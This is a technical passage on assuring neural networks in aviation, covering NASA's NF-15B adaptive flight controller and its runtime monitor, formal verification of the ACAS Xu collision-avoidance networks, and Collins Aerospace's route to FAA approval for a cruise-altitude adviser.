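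Pitch, roll and yaw each had a small network that multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results, with no further layers. The pitch network had seven weights, and engineers could explain the purpose of every one. For example, one weight fed the roll command into the pitch control to cancel unwanted pitching when the aircraft rolled. This design is close to the readable architecture that Kurd and Kelly had asked for, but it limits what the flights can show about modern networks with millions of weights. However, the troubles described below came from learning inside a feedback loop, and a larger network would have them too.

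### Why the error should stay bounded

A standard argument, due in its general form to the Russian mathematician Lyapunov, explains why engineers thought this could be safe. It is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let *e* be the tracking error, such as the difference between the aircraft's roll rate and the reference model's. Let *w* be the weight error, meaning the difference between the network's weight and the ideal one, and let *f*(*x*) be the input that the weight multiplies. Then

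*e*′ = −*a e* + *w f*(*x*), and the learning rule sets *w*′ = −*g e f*(*x*).

Here a prime means the rate of change, *a* is the strength of the ordinary feedback and *g* is the learning rate, both positive. With an ideal weight, *w* is zero and the error dies away. With a wrong weight, the second term keeps disturbing the aircraft, and the learning rule moves the weight in the direction that opposes the error. Now combine both errors in one quantity, which acts like a store of energy:

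*V* = *e*²/2 + *w*²/(2*g*).

Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *e e*′ + *w w*′/*g* = −*a e*² + *e w f*(*x*) − *e w f*(*x*) = −*a e*².

The two terms that contain the unknown weight error cancel, and what remains is never positive. *V* therefore never rises above its starting value, and both errors stay bounded. If the tracking error starts at 0 and the weight error at 2, the tracking error can never exceed 2/√*g*, which is 1 when *g* = 4.

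This kind of proof is valuable because it covers every set of weights that the learning rule can reach, whatever the pilot does with the stick, while a test normally covers only one set. It does not show that the network finds the ideal weight, because learning stops once the tracking error is gone. It also makes fast learning look attractive, since a larger *g* gives a tighter bound. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, cites a proof of this type that the F-15 system's tracking error and weights stay bounded.

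### How weights drift

The cancellation depends on the first equation being complete. A real aircraft also meets gusts, its sensors are noisy, and its structure bends in ways that the equations leave out. Put all of this into a disturbance *d*, no larger than *D*:

*e*′ = −*a e* + *w f*(*x*) + *d*, which gives *V*′ = −*a e*² + *e d*.

*V* still falls when the tracking error is larger than *D*/*a*. When the error is smaller, *V* may rise, and nothing in the equation then limits the weight. If *g* is 1 and a persistent disturbance keeps the product *e f*(*x*) at −0.1 on average, the weight changes by 0.1 every second, or 6 in a minute. The tracking error can stay small throughout, so an engineer who watched only that error would see nothing wrong until the weight was large enough to destabilise the aircraft.

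Delay has a similar effect, and it was substantial on the F-15. Burken and colleagues report a delay of four or five steps of the loop, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, between the network's computer and the flight computer. When the pilot moved the stick, the aircraft lagged behind the reference model, and the learning rule treated the lag as an error to correct. One of the network's inputs came from the ordinary feedback, which was calculated from the same error, so the input and the error usually had the same sign and the weight tended to grow in one direction only. A larger weight meant a higher gain, which eventually caused oscillation. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster, even after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

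Control engineers have three usual repairs, and each has a cost.

A **dead zone** switches learning off while the error is small. If its edge is at *D*/*a*, it covers exactly the range in which *V* could rise. However, the network then does not learn from small errors that matter. NASA set its dead zones at 120% of the errors it saw in simulations of a healthy aircraft flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres.

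**Leakage** pulls every weight back towards zero, so a weight lasts only if errors keep renewing it. The drawback is that correct weights decay too.

**Projection** stops a weight at a fixed boundary. NASA used a simple version, with an upper and a lower limit for each weight. This guarantees that the weights stay bounded, but setting the limits requires knowing in advance how large the weights must be to handle an unforeseen failure.

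### Flying with a jammed tail

The harder of NASA's two simulated failures froze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. The team froze it either at its normal position for level flight or 2 or 4 degrees from that position. When the pilot then pulled the stick, the aircraft pitched half as strongly as it should have and also rolled. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that it rolled more than it pitched.

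Two pilots flew close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 worst. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2 and 7 to 9 as Level 3. The target was to improve handling by a whole level. These are the ratings for holding a precise position:

| Frozen position | Pilot A, no network | Pilot A, network | Pilot B, no network | Pilot B, network |
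|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network gave no consistent improvement, and for Pilot B it twice produced Level 3 handling in roll. The cause was pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. Pilot A had better results. With the tail frozen 2 degrees off, he said the aircraft felt less sluggish, and measurements showed that his pitch inputs caused about 30% less unwanted roll.

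Ratings from two project pilots who flew the conditions in a known order can't establish how good the system was. Pilot A's rating of the first failure also changed from 5 on one flight to 3 on a later one, both times without the network. He had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. The network was therefore learning from the behaviour of a pilot who was also adapting.

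Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation by copying the final weights from a flight into a mathematical model and changing them one at a time. The weight that fed roll into pitch caused most of the problem. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal again, but brought back the unwanted pitching that the weight had reduced. Increasing a weight in the roll network from 0.15 to 0.5 in magnitude corrected the roll response with no apparent drawback. The learning rule had not made this change because every roll error during the task fell inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent harmful learning.

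This is the project's best evidence for transparency. The engineers could find the cause of the oscillation because they knew what each weight meant. But they found it after the flight, and that knowledge had not enabled them to predict the oscillation.

### A real gain in stability, and weights that never settled

The other failure involved the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. The F-15 relied on their movement to remain stable, and NASA made it less stable by reducing or reversing that movement. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the strength of the tail control could fall before the aircraft became unstable. At the most severe setting flown with the network, this margin was 1.7 decibels (a loss of about 18% in strength) without learning and 5.0 decibels (about 44%) with it. At the three milder settings,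 learning raised the margin by between 1.0 and 3.4 decibels.

These are the project's strongest results in favour of adaptation. Bosworth's analysis held the neural network's weights fixed at their average over the manoeuvre, because the standard calculation does not work for a system that keeps changing. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary, though checks with weights from other moments supported it.

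The weights kept changing in flight. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the most severe setting, one weight reached its limit and the gain rose again. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely but lost some of its margin against oscillation at high frequencies. Bosworth warned that this could eventually make the structure vibrate. The learning rule contained no measure of that margin, so it would respond only once oscillations had begun. The X-15's controller, by contrast, monitored for oscillation and lowered its gain when it occurred.

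In the third version, generation 2a, Burken and colleagues removed the input that made weights grow in one direction. They also replaced the many dead zones with one for each axis, slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, and made the weights decay at every step. With the left stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average rating for precise flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the second generation and 3 with the new version. In banking manoeuvres, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second to 7. Burken and colleagues caution that there were too few ratings to be definitive, but the measured errors also improved.

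The redesign reduced drift but did not eliminate it. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that four of the yaw weights grew throughout each run when the new version was tested in a simulator with no failure. The weights stayed small and did little harm in those tests. A proof that weights are bounded does not guarantee that they will stop changing.

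The engineers had also needed to tune the second generation extensively in simulation to make it work. Bomben and colleagues wrote that this contradicts the promise of robustness to an unforeseen failure, which was the reason for having a learning network.

### Forgetting

Even a network that learns each situation well is at risk of the forgetting that Kurd and Kelly wanted to rule out. Suppose a jammed tail requires a weight of 1 at cruising speed and 3 on the slow approach to land. A network with a single weight has to replace the 1 to learn the 3. If the pilot then abandons the landing and accelerates, the network starts with the wrong weight at a bad moment. A larger network has more weights, but it shares them between many situations, so a change that helps in one can still do damage in another.

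The F-15 flights show signs of this. Bosworth observed that one of the pitch weights grew during some manoeuvres and shrank again when the pilot pushed the nose down after a turn. The team also tried special manoeuvres to train the network before a task in which Pilot A tracked another aircraft through a turn. His rating for getting on target improved from 4 to 3 with the tail frozen 4 degrees off, but worsened from 3 to 5 with it frozen 2 degrees off. One pilot's ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that training the network on one manoeuvre does not always prepare it for the next.

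Weight decay is designed to make the network gradually forget what it has learned. For example, if each step keeps 99.9% of a weight, the weight halves in less than nine seconds when it receives no new errors. This helps if the weight was wrong, but does harm if it was compensating for a jam that is still there.

NASA had chosen the first-generation learning network partly for its long-term memory. It could add neurons for new conditions and retrieve corrections based on speed, altitude and the positions of the control surfaces. That network never controlled the aircraft, and the second-generation network had no such memory. In the 2006 flights, the second-generation network learned at only one combination of speed and altitude, so the flights did not test whether it would keep what it had learned at one combination after learning at another. Its weights could change 80 times a second, so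 engineers could not retest it before each change, as developers of a medical device can before releasing a pre-approved update.

### The monitor that let it fly

NASA did not rely on the stability proof to protect the pilot. The network ran as experimental software on a single computer with no backup, while the main flight controls had four independent channels. The worst case the team considered was a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that drives a control surface as far as it will go. A fault in the network's computer could cause one even if the learning rule was perfect.

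A runtime monitor in the main flight computers therefore checked the network's commands. If it found a problem, it disconnected the network and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls. With this design, engineers need strict evidence for the monitor, which is simple enough to verify with conventional methods. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10 million of these. Dangerous commands then reach the controls about once in a billion hours, even if engineers have proved little about the network.

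Designing even a simple monitor took two attempts. The first version compared the aircraft's movements with fixed limits. When Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, six times normal gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor never disconnected the network.

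The second monitor checked the network's commands before the aircraft had time to respond. It kept a slowly moving window around the command, which could change at any speed inside the window. A command that reached the edge was held there, and learning stopped. If it stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the monitor disconnected the network. The monitor limited the aircraft to about 2.3 g in the same simulated pitch hardover. The team tested it by inserting hardovers at half-second intervals through whole manoeuvres, which gave 40 simulations for a 20-second manoeuvre.

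*Science of Safe AI* (2025) identifies the lack of ground truth as a general limit on runtime monitoring, since a monitor has no correct answer to check the output against. NASA's monitor avoided this problem by checking only how fast and how far a command moved. It could therefore miss a wrong command that moved slowly and by a moderate amount. The network was still connected when it caused the roll oscillation that Pilot B rated at 7. The monitor also disconnected the network a few times during aggressive flying, which an emergency may require.

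The team also adjusted the window's settings to the type and size of each failure, which it knew because it had chosen the failure. The network was supposed to work without this information, and nobody could supply it to the monitor in a damaged aircraft.

### When the fallback has to cope

Even with a monitor, safety depends on the fallback, which must be able to control the aircraft at the moment of switching. If the conventional controls in the example above fail to recover the aircraft after one switch in 100, the system loses control about once in 10,000 hours, however good the monitor is.

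The pilots insisted that no switch between control modes should jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. Bomben and colleagues explain that the team ruled out freezing the tail at larger angles because a sudden return to the conventional controls would have been too violent. The need for a safe fallback therefore limited how severe a failure the team could test the network on in flight.

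NASA's fallback also benefited from the failures being simulated, because disconnecting the network gave the pilot back a sound aircraft. After real damage, the tail would still be jammed. Switching back to the conventional controls would be most dangerous when they could not control the aircraft alone, which is also when the network would be most useful. A designer could add a second fallback built for damaged aircraft, but it would have to handle the same unforeseen failures that had made a learning network attractive.

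According to Brat in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, by 2021 NASA's research on assuring neural networks dealt mostly with networks that had finished learning before use. But the need that led to the F-15 project remains. The researchers who met for *Science of Safe AI* in 2025 still wanted control systems that could respond to dangers nobody had specified in advance, and they listed the certification of learning-based controllers as an unsolved problem.

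## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

A network that has stopped learning has fixed weights, so its properties are much easier to prove than those of the F-15's network. The best-known proofs concern 45 small prototype networks for deciding whether an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes near. Researchers have checked these networks repeatedly since 2017, so they are also a good benchmark for progress in verification methods.

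### A table too big for the aircraft

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of possible collisions. For its planned successor, ACAS X, engineers modeled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, and a computer calculated the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds. For ACAS Xu, the unmanned version, the result is a lookup table of more than 2 GB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that engineers had already reduced the number of entries by a factor of about 180. By comparison, a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB of memory.

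Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen times and the five possible pieces of previous advice. Each network takes the other five inputs and has a total of 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

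These networks have an advantage over most others because the table lists the right answers for millions of situations. But the networks also give answers for situations between the table's entries, where no right answers are listed. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed them all, the 3/*n* rule would only support an upper bound of about 2 failures per million encounters.

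### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties that good advice should have. The third says that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distance ρ in feet, bearing θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds *v* in feet per second:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980 and *v*_int ≥ 960, then *s*_clear > min(*s*_weak left, *s*_weak right, *s*_strong left, *s*_strong right).

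Their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that met the conditions on the left and violated the one on the right. If it proved that no such input existed, the property held.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
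| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Held for all | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Held for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
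| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| 9 | Near intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, the property held in 130 and failed in 36, and the check ran out of time in 5. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing.

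When property 8 failed, Reluplex produced an input on which the network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a discrepancy seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The failures of property 2 led to no change, because the team decided it was acceptable for the networks to strongly favour repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness by checking whether a small change to all the inputs at once could change the advice. They tried five arbitrary starting points on one network. For three points, they proved that the advice stayed the same under the largest changes they allowed. For the other two, they could prove this only for changes a quarter as large.

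### Why proofs are hard

A network with just two neurons shows the difficulty. Take

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1,

and suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is always below 1.5. The quickest method is to bound each neuron separately. Each gives at most 1, so *y* is at most 2. That is true, but it is too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because it lets both neurons reach 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

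Splitting the problem into cases removes the contradiction. If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first neuron gives 0, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1, and the property holds in both cases. Within each case the formula is linear (a straight line), and computers have long been able to solve linear problems efficiently.

Checking every case separately is impractical because *n* neurons that can each be on or off may have 2^*n* combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Reluplex avoids most of these by delaying splits, in which it considers a neuron's on and off cases separately. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits on the neuron only after five repairs. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Often, after Reluplex had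 split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the rest was on or off. Property 3 took about 1,240 splits per network.

No such improvement can be guaranteed to work on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then the expression

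1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*))

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, so a single neuron can represent the statement "*a* or *b* or *c*". A network can add up many such statements, and the sum equals their number only if all of them are true at once. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

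NP-completeness also affects how easily an engineer can check the verifier's answer. Anyone can confirm that a property fails by running the network on the counterexample, but there may be no short proof that a property holds, and without one the engineer has to trust the verifier.

The result concerns the worst case, and better bounds have made ordinary cases much easier. Many newer verifiers bound each neuron with a sloping line instead of a constant. In the example, max(0, *x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and max(0, −*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every *x*, which proves the property without splitting. These lines keep the information that one neuron falls as the other rises, which the separate constant bounds lost.

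### From ten days to a few seconds

Since 2020 an annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

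The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easy problems. The competition tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all 186, mostly in under five seconds each. Judging by the order of the instances, property 1 holds for the four networks where it was unresolved in 2017. Property 7, also unresolved in 2017, is false, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The network can therefore advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. This failure already existed in 2017, which is a good reason not to treat a timeout as even weak evidence of safety.

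Progress on larger networks is less even, and size alone does not explain which ones are hard:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Instances | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
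| A large image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of neurons that could be either active or inactive within the permitted inputs matters more. An ACAS Xu property may cover a wide range of distances and speeds, but the networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller pieces. This is rarely practical for images with thousands of pixels, so properties of image networks usually concern small changes to one particular picture. Even these can be difficult to verify. The winner solved only 38 of 60 instances from image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify.

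The 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed in an engineering project. The people who proposed the problems often removed easy ones, and they chose the hard image instances partly because a leading tool had already failed on them. But a deliberately simple entry that only searched for counterexamples and calculated bounds solved 46% of the main track.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, for a total of 1,135 such answers. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of them because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it printed. But NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and even the winner gave one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

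The competition's organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. One set of problems with known answers consists of logic puzzles turned into networks, as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100 problems in this set.

The results for the vision transformers lacked such a check. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the overall winner could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The proposers had removed most of the instances with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "holds" would have done as well. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. That would help regulators too, because a safety case could then depend on a small checker instead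 of a large and changing verifier.

### AI-assisted proof

Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, is largely the work of an AI system. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. It also found a counterexample that no other tool found, in the hard set of image classifiers.

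AI has therefore made it much quicker to build a strong verifier, but so far it has done little to extend what verifiers can prove. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, along with a search method its makers call "maybe new", and it solved fewer of the hard image instances than the winner.

An AI system could also write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Daggitt (2026) explains that this is awkward for networks because proof assistants are slow at large calculations. Merely writing down a network may crash one, since even networks that developers consider small can have tens of millions of weights. The ACAS Xu networks are far smaller, but a proof about any of them is still mostly a long calculation with particular weights, and it is hard to see what idea would shorten it.

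### The wrong property, and rounding

A correct proof is only as useful as the property it proves. The engineers decided that the networks were behaving correctly when 35 of them failed Property 2, even though the property had sounded reasonable. A property that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because it will hold and nobody will have a reason to look at it again.

Property 3 is a useful check for one kind of absurd advice, but it proves little about whether the aircraft would avoid each other. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet apart they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The property also accepts a turn in either direction. Its conditions cover only about one part in 40 million of a network's input space by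 volume, although volume understates the importance of head-on encounters.

The proof may also assume slightly different arithmetic from what the aircraft's computer uses. Verifiers usually model exact arithmetic, but computers round at each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding from right to left gives 0.6. If two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, a difference of this size can change which one is selected.

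Rounding also affects the verifier. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and warned that they could not guarantee their results. One of those results may be wrong. They reported that 35 of 36 networks failed property 2, but the 2026 competition results, read in order, show 34 failures among the same 36. Neither paper explains the difference.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a property's limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline answers can still depend on the software that runs the network. PyRAT, the tool that came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Other tools verify the program instead of the formula, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*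 (2025) provides 912 pieces of code with known answers for testing them. Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need, for example that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by more than any possible rounding error.

### Proving the whole loop

Even the right property, proved exactly, covers each advisory separately and not the path that a series of advisories produces. Suppose a property required a turn whenever an intruder was ahead, at any distance. A network that alternated every second between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy it. At 980 feet per second, the aircraft would be only about 500 feet to one side of its original line after 20 seconds, while a steady strong turn would have moved it more than 9,000 feet.

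To rule this out, engineers have to verify the network together with the movement of both aircraft. They start with a set of possible situations, find every piece of advice the network could give in them, and calculate all the situations the aircraft could be in a second later. They then repeat the process from this new set. If none of the sets includes a collision, no encounter that began in the first set can end in one.

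These sets tend to grow. If two aircraft are 10,000 to 10,300 feet apart and approach each other at 900 to 1,000 feet per second, they will be 5,000 to 5,800 feet apart after five seconds. The range of uncertainty has grown from 300 feet to 800. A larger set may lead to several different pieces of advice, and the calculation has to cover them all. Verifiers usually also include some situations that could never occur, because this keeps the shapes of the sets simple. The calculation can then include a collision that could not happen in a real encounter, and the proof fails even though the system is safe.

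The method has worked for simplified systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the researchers behind the ACAS Xu networks, proved in 2019 that open-source versions of the networks avoid collisions under stated assumptions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later compared several methods for such systems and found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

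The 2026 competition also included control loops. In one set of 80 instances, a network controlled a simulated drone, and the tools had to check a quantity *V* like the one in the stability argument for the F-15. Two tools solved all 80. In another set, each system was described by two to six quantities, and the tools checked whether it could ever leave a set of safe states. Three tools solved all 12 instances. These results are encouraging for small controllers, but in the drone problem, a second small network approximated the laws of motion. The proof therefore applies to an approximation of the drone, and someone still has to show that the approximation is close enough.

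Collision avoidance is also harder to verify because people may be part of the control loop. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adopts an operating concept in which a pilot judges whether it is safe to follow the advice before doing so. A proof would have to assume how long the pilot takes to decide, what the pilot then does, and how the other aircraft moves.

### Storing the exceptions

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes checking the network's advice at every entry in the reference table instead of proving a few properties. Where the network's advice differs from the table's, the developers store the correct advice in a smaller table of exceptions. A simple program then checks the exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no match. This resembles a runtime monitor, but the developers find all the wrong answers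 in advance.

The team built a Safety Net for each of two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of exceptions | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |
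| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

With the exceptions included, both systems agree with the reference at every entry. The developers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, but the table has no other entries on which the networks could fail. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply because the test covers every entry. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on the workstation, which is fast enough because the aircraft needs one per second.

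The guarantee covers only the table entries, however. Real distances and angles fall between them, and the program rounds each situation to the nearest entry. If the turning system's 41 values for the intruder's bearing are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the program could misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. The original collision-avoidance tables blend neighbouring entries instead. An earlier Safety Net, built by Damour and colleagues in 2021, did cover the space between entries. They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network over each whole box, but only for a single pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left. Both versions would reproduce any mistake in the table.

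The new systems also probably don't save any memory. The paper compares them with the 4 GB or more that the real ACAS X table would need, but they replace much smaller tables. Since the program always moves to the nearest entry, the developers could store only the best advice for each entry, in order, at one byte apiece. These lists would take about 2 MB for turns and 36 MB for climbs and descents, compared with 5 MB and 223 MB for the Safety Nets, and would give the same advice without a network. The paper estimates that better storage could reduce the larger Safety Net to about 20 MB, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would reduce the 36 MB list to 18 MB.

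A network might still be worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu system, where a plain list would be enormous. The team estimates that the list would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 54,000 in the simplified turning system. If each network still got 99.65% of its entries right, it would need about 4 million exceptions. At the 13 bytes per exception the paper suggests for the smaller system, 40 networks would need about 2 GB for exceptions alone, four times the memory of the GE computer.

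## A cruise-altitude adviser and its route to approval in the United States

An airliner's best cruising altitude depends on its weight, the wind and the air temperature, and usually rises during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. A conventional algorithm can calculate it, but needs a lot of computing time. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, trained a compact neural network to give pilots the answer instead, and called the function Recommended Cruise Level (RCL). Like the ACAS Xu networks, the RCL network imitates an existing reference, and the FAA has agreed on a way to approve it.

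Collins chose the function mainly for the sake of that agreement. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, said that RCL was not a new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself" (quoted in Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

### Why Collins chose a minor function

RCL is at level D, the least strict. A bad recommendation would usually waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. If aviation approved software by counting failures, the limit here would be about one failure per 1,000 flight hours, and the 3/*n* rule would require only 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months.

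The developers of a neural network can supply the usual evidence for level D. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that developers can treat level D software as a black box. They test whether it meets its requirements, but say very little about how it works inside and nothing about unintended functions. Structural coverage becomes compulsory only at level C.

Cofer, who also works for Collins, suggested a few additions for a network at this level. Developers would describe its basic architecture, its training and verification data, and its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is meant to work in. For a cruise-altitude network, the domain could be a minimum and maximum for each input, and a few lines of conventional code can check those limits in flight.

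### What the FAA agreed to

When existing guidance does not cover part of a project, the FAA can use an issue paper to record how the applicant may show compliance with the rules. Collins started this process with a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the white paper described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. It also explained how Collins had collected and selected the data and trained the network, and gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements.

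Ford said Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. The FAA then approved an issue paper accepting these kinds of evidence for RCL. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only a small part of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if applicants supply enough data and analysis. The agreement supports this conclusion for one simple function at the lowest of the four levels. Their account gives no figures for RCL's accuracy or the amount of testing, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the FAA was. Even with an issue paper, the manufacturer must still produce the evidence, and installing the equipment needs separate approval.

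It is unclear whether any aircraft now uses RCL. *ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, stated in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components. Ford spoke in 2025 of having proved that certification was possible, but Evans's account does not mention an aircraft flying with RCL. Neither Collins nor the FAA appears to have announced its entry into service.

### A limit on the error everywhere

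However many inputs Collins tests, the network could still be badly wrong somewhere between them. At level D the consequences would be small, but a stricter level would require ruling this out. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents Collins's method for doing so. The method works for networks that approximate a known function of a few inputs, each with a fixed range. Engineers divide the space of possible inputs into cells and prove a limit on the error in each cell.

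Let *E*(*x*) be the difference between the network's answer and the reference answer for input *x*. Suppose that *E* changes by at most 2 per unit of input. Engineers divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells with a half-width of 0.01, and compare the two answers at the centre *c* of every cell. If the answers never differ by more than 0.03 at a centre, then for every *x* in the cell

|*E*(*x*)| ≤ |*E*(*c*)| + 2 · |*x* − *c*| ≤ 0.03 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05.

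If one unit of output stands for 10,000 feet, the network's output is never more than 500 feet from the reference's. With cruise levels 1,000 feet apart, rounding could put its advice at most one level away from the reference's.

This bound, unlike one from the 3/*n* rule, has no confidence level and does not depend on whether the test inputs resemble real flights. It also covers the gaps between the checked points. The German Aerospace Center's Safety Nets avoided such gaps by rounding each situation to the nearest table entry.

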